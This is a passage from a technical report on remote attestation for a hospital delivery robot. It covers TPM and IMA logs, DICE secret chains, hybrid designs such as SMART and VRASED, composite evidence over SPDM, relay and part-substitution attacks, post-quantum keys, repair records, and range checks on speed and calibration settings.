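The log's usefulness depends on which files IMA's rules cover. Rules that cover only programs the kernel executes would leave out a learned model's weights, which a program reads as data. If the rules covered every file, a robot working normally could fill its log with violations that look like tampering. IMA records a violation when one program writes to a file that another is reading, because the hash may not match what the reader got. This could happen repeatedly if one program keeps updating the robot's map while the planner reads it.

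Long periods without a restart cause another problem, because IMA does not measure a file again if it has already recorded the same hash. Suppose a robot starts the day with planner version 7, switches to version 8, then goes back to version 7 because of a fault. The log contains one entry for each version and does not show which is running. A restart gives a clean log, and a robot could restart on its charger, so its update procedure should include a restart.

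IMA also misses changes an attacker makes to a program in memory after the kernel has measured the file. A later section covers other methods for detecting attacks on running code.

### DICE for the motor drives

*SMART* (El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues, 2012) notes that a TPM chip costs nearly as much as a small microcontroller. Adding one to each motor drive could therefore nearly double the price of the drive's processor. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), the industry body behind the TPM, wrote a cheaper approach, the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), for designers of components that have no access to a TPM.

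DICE replaces the protected registers with a chain of secrets. During manufacture each chip gets its own random secret, s₀. After every reset, a small piece of trusted code hashes the first program it is about to start, giving the measurement m₁, and computes a new secret. Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) allows either of two formulas:

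- s₁ = H(s₀ ‖ m₁)
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, m₁)

HMAC, a standard way of hashing a message with a secret key, protects s₀ better than the plain hash. Before the first program starts, the hardware locks s₀ until the next reset, and the program receives only s₁. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* derives a new secret at every later stage with sₙ₊₁ = KDF(sₙ, H(inputs)), where the key derivation function KDF turns one secret into another. The inputs include the next program's code, its configuration, the authority that approves boot software, and whether the device is in normal, debug or recovery mode.

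In a motor drive, the sequence might be as follows.

1. The trusted code hashes the drive's boot loader and derives s₁.
2. It derives a pair of keys from s₀ and another from s₁. With the key from s₀ it signs a certificate that contains the public key from s₁ and the boot loader's measurement.
3. It locks s₀, wipes its own private key and hands s₁ and the certificate to the boot loader.
4. The boot loader does the same for the motor-control firmware, producing s₂ and a second certificate, and destroys s₁.

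The firmware can then sign the verifier's nonce with a key that it derives from s₂. The verifier follows the certificate chain back to the certificate that the manufacturer issued for the key derived from s₀, and reads the measurements recorded in the chain.

If someone loads doctored firmware that allows a higher wheel speed, the boot loader computes a different hash and the firmware receives a different secret, s₂′. The firmware cannot compute s₂ because s₁ no longer exists. It can still sign a nonce, but the certificate for its key contains the hash of the doctored firmware. A doctored boot loader could issue a false certificate for the firmware, but its own certificate, signed one stage earlier, would contain the doctored boot loader's hash.

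This suits a motor drive because a short chain of certificates does the job without an extra chip or a growing event log. The derivation runs only at startup, before the drive has to control a motor. Drive firmware seldom changes, so the keys that depend on it seldom change either. When the maker sends an update, the new code automatically gets new secrets, which Trusted Computing Group (2023) presents as a way to recover a device after bad code has leaked a secret.

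A leak is serious until then, because anyone who has s₂ can impersonate the genuine firmware from another machine. The TCG specification leaves the protection of derived secrets largely to the manufacturer. It is stricter about debug ports, which matter on a robot that strangers can open. Whenever a debug port is active, any attempt to read s₀ must fail or return an unrelated value. Under Google's profile, a drive that boots in debug mode also gets different secrets, so it can't pass as a drive in normal service.

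### Controllers with neither a TPM nor DICE

Researchers once hoped to use timing to attest small controllers that hold no protected secret. The verifier sends a nonce, the controller computes a checksum over its memory, and the verifier rejects a late answer. Malware has to run extra instructions to hide itself from the checksum, which delays the answer.

This timing check fails over a network for two reasons. First, if an honest controller needs 100 milliseconds and an infected one 103, the verifier cannot tell them apart when the Wi-Fi delay varies by 20 milliseconds. Second, the controller holds no secret, so any faster computer with a copy of the genuine firmware can compute the right answer for it and send it in time. The check therefore requires what El Defrawy and colleagues call "adversarial silence", meaning that the device talks only to the verifier during the check. The autonomy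 computer is a few centimetres from the motor drive and could supply the answer, so a short cable between verifier and drive would not solve the problem if malware had infected both the drive and the autonomy computer.

El Defrawy and colleagues responded with SMART, the first hybrid design, in which software does the hashing and a little added hardware protects the key. It has four parts: a routine in read-only memory, a stored key, a circuit that lets the processor read the key only while running that routine, and a reset that wipes memory after any violation. The verifier sends a nonce and a range of addresses. The routine turns off interrupts (signals that make a processor drop its current task), uses the key to compute an HMAC over that memory, and returns the result. Malware cannot jump into the middle of the routine because the hardware allows entry only at the first instruction.

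SMART's designers checked its routine, only about 500 lines of C, by inspection and with tools for finding memory errors and leaked secrets, but they missed a flaw. De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues found in *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation* (2018) that SMART treated turning off interrupts as instantaneous. An attacker could have interrupted the routine in the brief gap before interrupts stopped and obtained the key.

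VRASED is a remote attestation design with computer-checked proofs. It targets very small processors such as Texas Instruments' MSP430, which has 4 to 16 kilobytes of working memory.

- The added hardware watches seven signals from the processor and forces a reset if any rule is broken, for instance if code outside the routine reads the key or an interrupt arrives during the routine. A model checker, a program that examines every state a design can reach, confirmed that the hardware enforces each rule.
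- The HMAC software comes from HACL*, a library whose developers had already proved that it matches the published standard, stays within its own memory and runs in a time that does not depend on the key.
- A theorem prover showed that these parts together imply two results. The answer reflects the memory as it was when the routine began, and an attacker who controls all other software has a negligible chance of producing a valid answer for memory contents that the device did not have.

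The proofs assume that the processor behaves as its manual describes, that the compiler translates the code faithfully, and that nobody attacks the hardware physically. The last assumption is the hardest to accept for a robot that operates in public.

VRASED would also be hard to use in a moving robot. An interrupt during its attestation routine resets the processor, but a motor drive has to respond to its motor many times a second. The robot would have to be parked with its brakes on before anyone checked its drives. An attacker who could send attestation requests at will might stall a wheel, so a robot should use VRASED's optional feature that authenticates requests before answering them.

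The same HMAC key creates and checks an answer, so anyone able to check one could also forge one. The lift company couldn't treat a drive's HMAC as independent proof if the hospital held the key. The natural verifier is another computer inside the robot, which would then sign its own reports to outside parties. A robot maker also cannot install VRASED on drives it has already bought, because VRASED changes the processor.

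Some processors fall between these tiny chips and full computers and run several programs at once, as a motion controller might. *PARseL* (De Oliveira Nunes, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) presents a partly verified root of trust for them, built on seL4, a small operating system kernel with a mathematical proof of correctness. PARseL needs memory-management hardware and secure boot but no custom circuits. It measures each program when it loads and requires a restart for any software update.

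### A complete profile, and what a robot version would need

RFC 9683 is valuable because it specifies the details that let products from different companies work together. A router that follows it leaves the factory with an identity certificate and an attestation certificate, both signed by the manufacturer and carrying the router's serial number. The RFC also defines how the router takes measurements, the format of its logs, how a verifier fetches quotes, and the format in which the software supplier publishes reference values.

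The authors limited the profile to network equipment and listed what they left out. Much of that list describes a robot.

| Matter | RFC 9683, for a router | A robot version |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Manufacturer's certificate with the serial number, private key in the TPM | The same, plus a rule for when a repairer replaces the main board |
| Small controllers | TPM or equivalent required | DICE certificates or a hybrid design allowed |
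| Parts from several companies | Out of scope if the end user integrates them | Covered, with reference values from each supplier |
| Sleep | Out of scope, as routers seldom sleep | Covered, for robots that sleep on a charger |
| Containers (isolated software packages) | Out of scope | Covered, if the maker ships ROS 2 software in them |
| Software already running | Continuous checks out of scope | At least the speed and stopping functions |
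| Connection | Network-management protocols | Wi-Fi and short-range radio at doors and lifts |
| Physical protection | The owner should provide some | Cannot be assumed |

The last row is the hardest because the profile's security argument relies on the owner keeping strangers away from the hardware. The other rows need careful specification work, part of which the IETF formats for evidence already cover.

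It's also unclear who would write a robot version. The Trusted Computing Group has working groups for vehicles, Internet-of-Things devices, network equipment and, since September 2026, space systems, but none for robots. The vehicle group is probably the closest, since a car, like a robot, contains controllers from many suppliers and stands in public places.

### Wrong code, wrong chip, wrong body

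A valid quote does not show that the code is good or right for the job. Fedorkow and colleagues leave the owner to establish that. The delivery robot might run an authentic release that its maker wrote for warehouses, with a top speed unsuitable for a ward, and every hash would still match the maker's signed list. The verifier needs a list for this model in this use, rather than a list of everything the maker has released.

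A quote may also come from the wrong machine. In a relay attack, a doctored robot receives the nonce, passes it to a clean robot elsewhere and returns the clean robot's quote as its own. RFC 9683 counters this with a pair of certificates, one for identity and one for attestation. The doctored robot has to prove its identity with its own key, and the verifier then checks that both certificates name the same serial number and have the same signer. The clean robot's attestation certificate names a different serial number, so the verifier rejects the quote.

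That defence is enough for a router, because the verifier only needs to know which router it is connected to. But the lift company needs to know which robot is standing in front of the doors. Suppose the doctored robot relays the conversation, identity check included, to a clean robot on the second floor. Both certificates match and the quote is correct, but they describe the robot on the second floor.

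Timing the reply would not catch a radio relay directly, because the relay adds less than a microsecond of travel time over a hundred metres, while the startup check that Gonzales and colleagues ran took about a third of a second. The lift would need a separate, very fast exchange with a radio tied to the robot's key, or an independent way to locate the robot, such as a camera or the hospital's own tracking system.

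A thief can also move the root of trust to another device. Fedorkow and colleagues warn that verifiers may be unable to tell a genuine device from a counterfeit that contains its TPM. Because the chip records whatever hashes it receives, the counterfeit can send it the genuine device's hashes.

Building the root of trust into the main processor makes it much harder for a thief to misuse it in another computer, since the thief would have to move the processor too, and the processor would measure its own software correctly. But many robots carry their autonomy computer on a removable module, which someone could move to a different body, perhaps one with worn brakes or a stronger motor. The quote would still be accurate, but it would describe only the computer. Ordinary repairs also replace boards, so a verifier can't treat every swapped board as an attack. Checking that the computer, drives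 and safety controller belong together requires evidence from all of them.

### Keys that must last as long as the robot

A robot bought in 2026 may still be working in 2038, and its quotes can be trusted only while their signature algorithm remains secure. Most attestation keys today use RSA or elliptic curves, both of which a large enough quantum computer would break. An attacker with such a computer could calculate the private key from the public key in the robot's certificate, then sign any hashes. Unless a trusted party had recorded the originals at the time, quotes stored as evidence after an accident would also lose much of their value, because an attacker could forge old ones.

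The US standards agency NIST has standardised quantum-safe replacements, ML-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for key exchange. Version 185 of the TPM specification, which the Trusted Computing Group published in March 2026, supports both, including ML-DSA attestation keys. The group's *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* (August 2026) separates chips that already meet its post-quantum requirements from those that owners can upgrade in the field. The upgrade must itself use quantum-safe cryptography, since an attacker who can forge the old signature could otherwise install a false update. The group's scheme for certifying such chips was not yet available at that time, so robot makers had to rely on their chip suppliers' word.

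Replacing the TPM does not update the certificates above it, the signatures on software updates and reference values, or the verifier's signed results. These must change too, or an attacker will target whichever one still uses the old algorithm.

DICE derives its chain of secrets using only hashing, which quantum computers weaken far less than elliptic-curve signatures, and Google's profile already accepts ML-DSA for the certificates. But if the first stage sits in read-only memory and signs with an elliptic curve, no update can change that signature scheme. The TCG specification also permits a first stage that the manufacturer can update, though this requires complete trust in the update process, because changes to that stage do not show up in the derived secrets. For a motor drive in service for a decade or more, the updatable version looks like the better choice, provided that quantum-safe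 signatures protect the updates.

ML-DSA-65 signatures are also large. Each takes 3,309 bytes, against 64 for the elliptic-curve scheme that Google recommends by default, and each stage's certificate contains a signature and a public key. One signature would fill most of the working memory on a chip with 4 kilobytes. The HMAC in VRASED avoids this problem, which is another reason to use shared keys on the smallest controllers and have a larger computer sign for outside parties.

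Robot makers also cannot rely on a single choice of post-quantum algorithm for the robot's whole life. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, although no production system was affected. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They named no algorithm, so robot makers cannot tell whether their attestation keys are affected, though the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. A buyer should therefore ask the maker how it would replace every key and algorithm in the robot, including those in the drives, and whether a technician would have to open the machine to do it.

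## Combining evidence from a robot's many computers

A quote from the autonomy computer covers only the software that computer measured. The motor drives and the laser scanner start from their own memory, so the autonomy computer's registers hold no measurement of their firmware. If someone has altered a drive's firmware, or changed the scanner's settings so that it ignores anything closer than a metre, the quote will contain the same measurements.

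NVD's *CVE-2020-10276*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw made public in 2020 in a robot's safety controller, which had a default password that anyone could find in the manual. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2020-10276* (2020) identifies the robot as the MiR100 from Mobile Industrial Robots. An intruder could load a program that disabled the emergency stop for objects too close to the robot. Navigation would keep working, so the change would be hard to detect before an accident. Even a valid quote from the navigation computer would not have revealed it.

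*Taxonomy of Composite Attesters* (Richardson, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) explains why the autonomy computer can no longer check the other parts by reading out and hashing their firmware. On old buses such as PCI, the main processor could reach the memory of every attached card directly. Newer connections such as USB work more like networks, and firmware inside the part handles each request, so doctored firmware can return a saved copy of the genuine firmware. To rule this out, each part needs a root of trust beneath its own firmware, such as DICE.

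### Layers and slots

RFC 9334 describes two ways of building evidence from several pieces. One is layered attestation, the pattern behind measured boot and DICE, where a boot loader that has been tampered with gives reason to distrust everything that starts after it.

A composite device contains several attesters, and a verifier has to appraise all of them to judge the whole device. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a large router with several slots. Each slot collects evidence about its own startup, but only the main slot, called the lead attester, can reach the verifier. It gathers the other slots' evidence, adds its own and sends everything on. This arrangement can nest, as when several routers work as one and a main router reports for the group. A delivery robot with a bought-in arm could nest its attesters in the same way, with the arm gathering evidence from its joints.

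The delivery robot needs both patterns, with layers inside each computer and a composite device across all of them. The table shows roots of trust a designer could reasonably choose, though drives and sensors already on sale may have none.

| Part | Likely root of trust | What its evidence can prove | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy computer | TPM, as a chip or inside the processor | Firmware, kernel, and the programs and files that IMA's rules cover | Any verifier with the robot maker's reference values |
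| Motion controller | DICE, or a small verified kernel | The firmware it started | The robot maker's verifier |
| Motor drives | DICE, or a key shared with another computer in the robot | Firmware, and current and speed limits if the drive measures them | The drive supplier's verifier, or the computer that shares the key |
| Safety controller | Its own key, through DICE or a security chip | The safety program and its settings | A verifier that the lift company accepts |
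| Laser scanner, cameras | DICE, or none | Firmware and settings, but not whether the lens is clean | The sensor supplier's verifier |
| Radio module | The supplier's own | Firmware version | The radio supplier, since the firmware is closed |

Someone also has to check that the robot's parts are combined correctly. Richardson and colleagues give this job to a separate verifier from the one that examines each part. The scanner's supplier can recognise good scanner firmware, but only the robot's maker knows that this model needs two scanners, one at each end.

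### Collecting the evidence

The autonomy computer has the network connection, so it is the natural place to gather evidence, but it also runs the most software and is the easiest part to attack remotely. *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation* (Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad, 2026), a draft written for servers, addresses this by having an untrusted program, the collector, fetch and forward evidence while a protected component, the lead attester, does the signing. On the delivery robot, the exchange would go as follows.

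1. The verifier sends the robot a nonce N.
2. The collector passes N to every part. Part *i* returns its evidence Eᵢ, which contains its measurements and N under its own signature.
3. The collector files each Eᵢ unaltered under a label ℓᵢ for its position, such as "left drive". It gives the lead attester the labels and the hashes dᵢ = H(Eᵢ).
4. The lead attester returns γ = Sign(*sk*ₗ, N‖*m*‖(ℓ₁, d₁)‖…‖(ℓₙ, dₙ)), where *sk*ₗ is its private key and *m* its own measurements. The signed list of labels serves as the claim about the robot's layout.
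5. The collector sends γ, the values it covers and all the Eᵢ to the verifier.

Each hash is 48 bytes, so a lead attester with ten parts handles 480 bytes of hashes, however long the parts' certificates are.

The verifier checks γ and N, confirms that the labels match the evidence it received, and recomputes every hash. It then checks each part's own signature and nonce, and whether the unit that signed is the one that belongs in that position. It compares the measurements with the suppliers' reference values only after these checks. The parts' own signatures are necessary because the lead attester hashes their evidence without evaluating it. If the verifier checked only γ, malware in the collector could forge the drives' evidence.

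### How a part answers: SPDM

The composite draft relies on existing protocols for the exchange in step 2, mainly the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM). The *SPDM Specification* from DMTF, an industry body that writes standards for managing computers, defines messages between a requester and a responder. In the robot, the collector would be the requester, and a drive or a scanner would be the responder.

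The requester and the part first agree on a protocol version and algorithms. The requester then fetches the part's certificates and sends a challenge with a random number. The part signs this number together with the earlier messages, so the signature check fails if anyone altered a message in transit, perhaps to force a weaker algorithm. Finally, the requester asks for measurements and supplies another random number, which here would be the verifier's N. The part returns numbered blocks, each holding a hash or raw data, and signs them together with N.

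One reserved measurement block describes the device's mode, which helps a verifier spot a drive left open for debugging. Makers can number most other blocks as they like, so block 3 might cover firmware on one drive and settings on another. A part may also be unable to measure itself again without a restart. In that case, it signs the new nonce together with a measurement from its last startup, and getting a fresh measurement requires resetting the part while the robot is parked.

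Sun and colleagues note that in SPDM 1.0 and 1.1 the signature on the measurements doesn't cover algorithm negotiation, and they advise anyone who needs that protection to require 1.2. OpenPRoT, an open specification for root-of-trust firmware, sets 1.2 as its minimum, but NVIDIA (2025) documents measurement collection from its devices over 1.1. In March 2026 DMTF announced that ISO and IEC had published SPDM 1.3.1 as an international standard, though a robot maker who wants ML-DSA signatures needs 1.4.0.

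The protocol was developed for servers with fast internal connections. Many robots link their drives by CAN, a bus from the car industry whose classic form carries up to eight bytes per message. One ML-DSA-65 signature would fill more than 400 messages and take about a tenth of a second to send at 500 kilobits per second. Wheel commands can take priority over that traffic, so the delay is tolerable for an hourly check, but it is too long for a check in every control cycle.

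### Missing, stale and substituted parts

If malware controls the autonomy computer, including the collector, and the left drive runs doctored firmware, the malware can try to hide the drive in several ways.

The nonce prevents malware from replaying evidence from last week, when the drive was clean, but the malware can still omit the drive's evidence. If the drive's label stays in the signed list, the verifier notices that the evidence is missing. If the malware drops the label too, γ is still valid, and the verifier can detect the gap only by checking a separate list of the parts this robot should have. Richardson and colleagues give the example of a car, where three wheels are too few but a fifth is acceptable if it is in the spare holder. The list therefore has to cover positions as well as numbers.

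The malware can also relay evidence from a clean drive in another robot, but that evidence is rejected if the verifier's list ties each position to a particular unit. Sun and colleagues concede that their format cannot detect the substitution without such a list. The list should therefore be kept by the verifier or in a file that the robot's maker signs, not under the robot's control.

An attacker who has also stolen the lead attester's key can invent the layout and the autonomy computer's measurements, but still cannot produce the drive's signature.

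A thief with time and tools could still defeat all of this by leaving the genuine drive connected to the bus, where it keeps answering challenges, while a doctored drive turns the wheel. Sun and colleagues put physical position and relays on the bus outside their scope, which is easier to accept for servers in a locked room than for a robot in a hospital corridor. The robot's safety controller could limit the damage by measuring wheel speed with its own sensor and stopping the robot if the speed exceeds the limit, whichever drive is turning the wheel.

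### Parts with no root of trust

Some parts have no permanent program and receive their code from the main computer at startup. If a maker chooses drives of this kind, the motion controller can hash the firmware before sending it, so that the motion controller's evidence also covers the drive. This works only if the drive has no other way to receive code.

A very small drive may have only a shared key, as in VRASED, so another computer in the robot has to verify it. Outside parties then need fewer reference values, but they have to trust the software that verifies the drive, so the evidence should include that software's hash.

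Other parts can be monitored from outside. *Attestation of Hardware Components* (Poulain and Kaci, 2026), a draft, would add the condition of the hardware to attestation evidence. The evidence could be a physical property such as temperature or power draw, the result of a self-test, an event, or a trace of activity. A separate sensor can take the measurement when the part cannot. The draft's threat model includes ageing and harsh surroundings as well as attackers, which suits robots because their brakes wear out. A self-test result can be passed, failed, degraded, not run or unknown, so a robot could report a brake as degraded if it still works but takes longer to stop the robot.

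The same reading may be normal in a cold loading bay and alarming in a warm ward, so the draft lets the evidence include the conditions at the time. However, an attacker who can falsify the reported temperature can make the verifier apply a more lenient reference value. An attacker could also tamper with the measurement itself after it leaves the sensor and before the attester signs it.

If none of these methods works, the verifier should list the part but draw no conclusion about it. Omitting it would make a robot with an unknown scanner look the same as one without a scanner.

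### Repairs

Suppose a technician replaces a robot's left drive. The new drive is genuine and runs approved firmware, but its identity is not on the verifier's list, so the robot cannot use the lift. If the hospital avoids this by accepting any genuine drive of the right model, it also accepts one that an attacker has opened and modified.

The better solution is a signed repair record that names the drive's position, the old unit and the new one. The verifier can then accept the new drive and stop accepting the old one, whose key still works after it is scrapped. The hospital could open its own doors to a robot whose repair record was signed by its own technicians. The lift company might require a signature from a repairer it recognises, and could admit the robot at reduced speed until that record arrives.

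The record should identify each part by a key that stays the same when its firmware is updated. DMTF's specification distinguishes a hardware identity key, which stays constant for the life of the unit, from alias keys, which may change with the firmware. If the record listed alias keys, an update that changed them would look like a swapped part. DMTF (2025) has also published a common format for describing replaceable units. These descriptions help with inventory, but an attacker can copy a serial number much more easily than a private key.

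### Buses without authentication

Signed evidence can cross an untrusted bus safely, because any change breaks the signature. The commands that follow are not protected on plain CAN, which has no built-in way to check who sent a message. An attacker who clips a small device onto the cable can send "1.5 metres per second" to a drive that passed attestation a minute ago, even though every computer in the robot still has the right firmware.

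SPDM offers a remedy because the two ends can agree on session keys during the same exchange and use them to authenticate later messages. Attestation then applies to the holder of the key that protects the commands. The drive must refuse commands that arrive outside the session, and the autonomy computer and motion controller should use the same arrangement. For drives that cannot do this, the fallback is again an independent speed limit in the safety controller.

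### From many verdicts to one decision

The simplest rule gives the robot the status of its worst part, which is also how the EAR format sets its overall status. This is safe but causes many false alarms. If a robot has twelve parts, each with an independent 1% chance on any day of failing the check for a harmless reason, such as a supplier publishing a new hash late, the robot fails on about 11% of days. Staff who see that many false alarms will start approving the robot by hand.

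Separate verdicts for each part avoid the problem, but the lift's controller would then need to know what every part does in every model of robot. Under a third rule, the lift considers only critical parts. This works only if those parts include everything that the stopping function needs, down to the brakes and their wiring. For example, a safety controller that relies on a laser scanner to detect people is no more trustworthy than the scanner, and on the MiR100 the flaw could also let an attacker alter the scanner's configuration.

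A verifier could do this work once and report a verdict for each function. For the lift, "can stop" would depend on the safety controller, the scanners and the brakes, while the verdict for the pharmacy door might depend on the autonomy computer and the drawer locks. The rules would also account for redundancy, so a robot with two independent brakes would get a warning if one were unknown, but a robot whose only brake is unknown would be refused. Someone who understands the robot's safety design, most likely its maker, has to write these rules, and the lift company would want to see them.

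Deshpande and colleagues propose sharing the checking among several verifiers. *TrustMee* (2026) instead uses one verifier built from separate checking programs with a common interface, each handling one kind of evidence. In a robot, this design could allow a checker for a new drive to be added without rewriting the rest of the verifier. The prototype combines cloud technologies, and its designers fix the combination in advance.

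### Should the safety controller attest independently?

On the MiR100, the safety controller matters most to the lift company, but the autonomy computer is the part an intruder is most likely to control. This is an argument for having the safety controller report independently, because an intruder who controls the autonomy computer could falsify any report it makes on the safety controller's behalf.

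Safety engineers have good reasons to resist adding attestation to the safety controller. The controller should be small enough to analyse completely, and attestation adds cryptography, keys and messages from outside. A slow signature calculation could delay a stop unless the designers prevent it. Every added interface also gives attackers another way in. The MiR100 was vulnerable through an interface for loading programs that was protected by a default password.

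The safety controller can have its own key without having its own network connection, which resolves much of this disagreement. It can sign its evidence together with the verifier's nonce, and the autonomy computer can carry the message. Malware on the autonomy computer can block the evidence but not forge it, and the lift treats missing evidence as a refusal. The controller needs no radio or network software. It can compute its hashes at startup, then either answer challenges only while the wheels are locked or leave the signing to a small chip beside it that cannot send it commands.

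Giving the safety controller its own radio would let staff confirm that the emergency stop still works after the autonomy computer has crashed in a lift doorway. A status light on the robot could show them much the same, so for a delivery robot this benefit hardly justifies a second radio.

Making the safety controller the lead attester for the whole robot would give it too much to do, since it would have to handle evidence from every supplier. It could still countersign the autonomy computer's evidence to show that both are in the same robot. Richardson and colleagues warn that a second signer must verify the first signature, or it becomes a "signing fool" that endorses anything it receives. That check adds code to the safety controller, and the signed layout already links the two computers for most purposes.

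## What the evidence should cover: software, settings, models and limits

The table lists ten claims that the delivery robot's evidence could include, whichever of its computers signs it. The frequencies are rough estimates for a robot in daily use.

| Claim | Who needs it | Is a hash enough? | Who supplies the reference value | How often it changes | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
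| Firmware and operating system | Everyone who admits the robot | Yes | The robot's maker and its parts suppliers | Every few months | That the code has no flaws |
| Application packages | The maker and the hospital | Yes, if the maker ships complete releases | The maker, and the hospital for its own additions | Every few weeks | That the programs behave well |
| ROS 2 access policies | The maker and the hospital | Only if every robot has the same policy | Whoever assembles the software | When a program joins or leaves | That a permitted program sends sensible commands |
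| Speed, force and area limits | The lift company and the hospital | No, they need a range check | The lift company and the hospital, from their risk assessments | Per site, sometimes per ward | That the robot obeys them |
| Sensor calibration | The maker and repairers | No, it needs a range check | The maker, as tolerances for the model | After repairs and knocks | That the sensor has not moved since |
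| Learned model weights | The maker and the hospital | Yes, to identify the model | The model's developer | With each retraining | That the model is safe |
| Control mode (autonomous or remotely driven) | The lift company and the hospital | No, it is a live value | The rules for each door and lift | Minute to minute | Who is driving, and how well |
| Location | The lift company and the hospital | No, it is a live value | The hospital's floor plan | Continuously | That the sensors received genuine signals |
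| Debug state | Everyone who admits the robot | No, it has a few fixed values | One rule for all robots in service | During repairs | That no undocumented port exists |
| Update history | The hospital, and investigators after an accident | Only as a seal on the log | The maker's release list and signed repair records | With each update | That the listed releases were safe |

### What a matching hash proves

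A hash suits anything that one party builds once and ships unchanged to many robots, such as firmware. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) explains that how much a verifier learns from a hash depends on what the supplier publishes. If the source code is open and the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same file, the verifier can compute the reference value itself. It can also do this from a published copy of the finished program. If the supplier publishes only the hash, the verifier can confirm only that a program with that hash is running. ROS 2 is open source but drive firmware usually isn't, so a verifier would have to trust what the supplier says about the drives.

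Haldar, Chandra and Franz add in *Semantic Remote Attestation* (2004) that users can apply any subset of a program's patches, in any order. Twenty optional patches have 2²⁰ subsets, over a million, even ignoring order. A robot maker avoids this by shipping each release as one complete image with one set of hashes. The problem returns when the hospital or an integrator installs extra packages, because somebody then has to supply reference values for each combination in use.

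Frequent updates also create a timing problem. Haldar and colleagues expected lists of approved software to lag behind new releases, and expected some users to delay patches so that their machines would keep passing. If the maker fixes a security hole on a Friday evening but the new hash doesn't reach the verifier until Monday, the lift will refuse patched robots all weekend while still carrying vulnerable ones. The maker should publish the new hash before sending the update. The verifier should accept both releases while the update spreads, then downgrade the old one to a warning.

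Debug state is much easier because one rule fits every robot in service. The EAT standard has a claim for it that distinguishes a port that is closed now from one that has stayed closed since startup. This matters because someone could open the port, alter the memory and close the port again before the next check.

### Why settings are harder than code

A maker can list every release it has shipped, but there are too many acceptable settings files to list. A robot with eight settings, each with ten sensible values, would have 100 million acceptable files, all with different hashes. Adding a comment to a file, or writing "1" instead of "1.0", also changes the hash without changing how the robot behaves.

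The maker also doesn't know enough to choose the values. It knows the highest speed the brakes can handle, but not that this hospital has a ramp outside radiology or that the children's ward wants slower robots. The hospital could approve each robot's file and give the verifier its hash. That works for six robots with stable settings, but the lift company would receive the hash of a file it has never seen, approved by the hospital, which might itself have raised the speed limit.

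Settings are better reported as readable claims that a verifier compares with a rule. For example, the verifier can check that a speed setting is no higher than a set maximum, and that every ward on the robot's list is also on the hospital's list. For robots with arms, published limits can supply part of the reference value. Feng and colleagues describe ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work alongside people, which tabulates how much force, pressure and energy the human body can tolerate.

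ROS 2 access policies fall between code and settings. A policy lists the topics that each program may publish to or read. If every robot of a model ships with the same policy, checking its hash is enough, but a hospital that adds a program has to extend the policy, which changes the hash. The verifier could then check a rule instead, for example that only one named program may publish speed commands. It should also check that security is switched on. ROS 2 has a permissive mode in which a program that can't find its security files starts without protection, so an attacker who deletes the files could leave the robot working but unprotected.

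### A speed limit of 3 metres per second

Suppose the maker sells the same robot to warehouses, where it may travel at 3 m/s, and to hospitals, where the limit is 1 m/s. The limit is a number in a settings file. Somebody at the hospital changes it from 1 to 3. The verifier receives this evidence:

- The hashes of the firmware, kernel, planner and motion-control program all match the maker's list.
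- The speed limit in force is 3.0 m/s.

Suppose a changed setting raises a robot's top speed from 1 m/s to 3 m/s. A verifier that checks only code would still accept the robot, because its code hasn't changed. If the robot weighs 100 kilograms, its kinetic energy at top speed rises from 50 joules to 450. If it brakes at 1.5 m/s², its stopping distance rises from 0.33 metres to 3 metres, which is longer than many lift cars.

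A range check with the rule 0 < *v* ≤ 1.0, where *v* is the speed limit in force, rejects a change to 3.0, and the verifier can report the reason in words that staff understand. If the hospital later lowers the limit to 0.7 for the children's ward, the robot still passes, whereas a hash of the settings file would change in both cases. The lower bound is needed because some software treats zero as "no limit". The claim also has to state its unit, since a limit of 1000 could mean millimetres per second.

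Checking each setting against its own allowed range can miss a dangerous combination. A robot moving at speed *v* needs a distance of *d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, where *t* is its reaction time and *a* its braking deceleration. With *t* = 0.3 seconds and *a* = 1.5 m/s², a robot moving at 1 m/s needs 0.63 metres. If its laser scanner triggers a stop only when a person is within 0.5 metres, the robot will hit them, even though its speed and scanner distance may both be within their allowed ranges. The verifier should therefore compute *d* and compare it with the scanner's setting.

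A wrong calibration value can also make a robot exceed a speed limit that looks correct. A controller calculates speed by multiplying how fast the wheel turns by the wheel's radius. If the radius is 0.1 metres and somebody enters 0.033, the controller turns the wheels three times too fast, and the robot travels at 3 m/s while its software records 1 m/s. A safety controller that relies on the same wrong radius will miss the error too. The evidence should therefore include the radius, and the range accepted for each robot model should be narrow. The evidence should also include a scanner's stored mounting angle and position, though these values won't change if a trolley knocks the bracket out of place.

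The claim about a limit should come from the computer that enforces it, preferably the safety controller, and should give the value that computer is using. ROS 2 lets one program change another's settings while it runs, so the settings file on disk may contain 1.0 when the motion controller is using 3.0. Even a program that nobody has tampered with would report the wrong value if it read the file.

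### Proving a property instead of a hash

The speed rule is a simple case of semantic or property-based attestation, in which the evidence shows that a property holds, such as "speed limit at most 1 m/s", whatever software provides it. Haldar and colleagues proposed a version in 2004. In their design, a trusted virtual machine, similar to the one that runs Java, ran programs and inspected or monitored them for a remote party. The remote party sent the virtual machine a small checking program containing its policy.

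One test of the idea used a simplified file-sharing network. The checker read each outgoing message and confirmed that the address in it was the sender's own and that any file on offer existed. Sending 5,000 messages took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds with or without the checks. But the network delay was far longer than the time needed for two simple checks, so the result is weak evidence of how checking would affect a controller that has to finish its work every few milliseconds.

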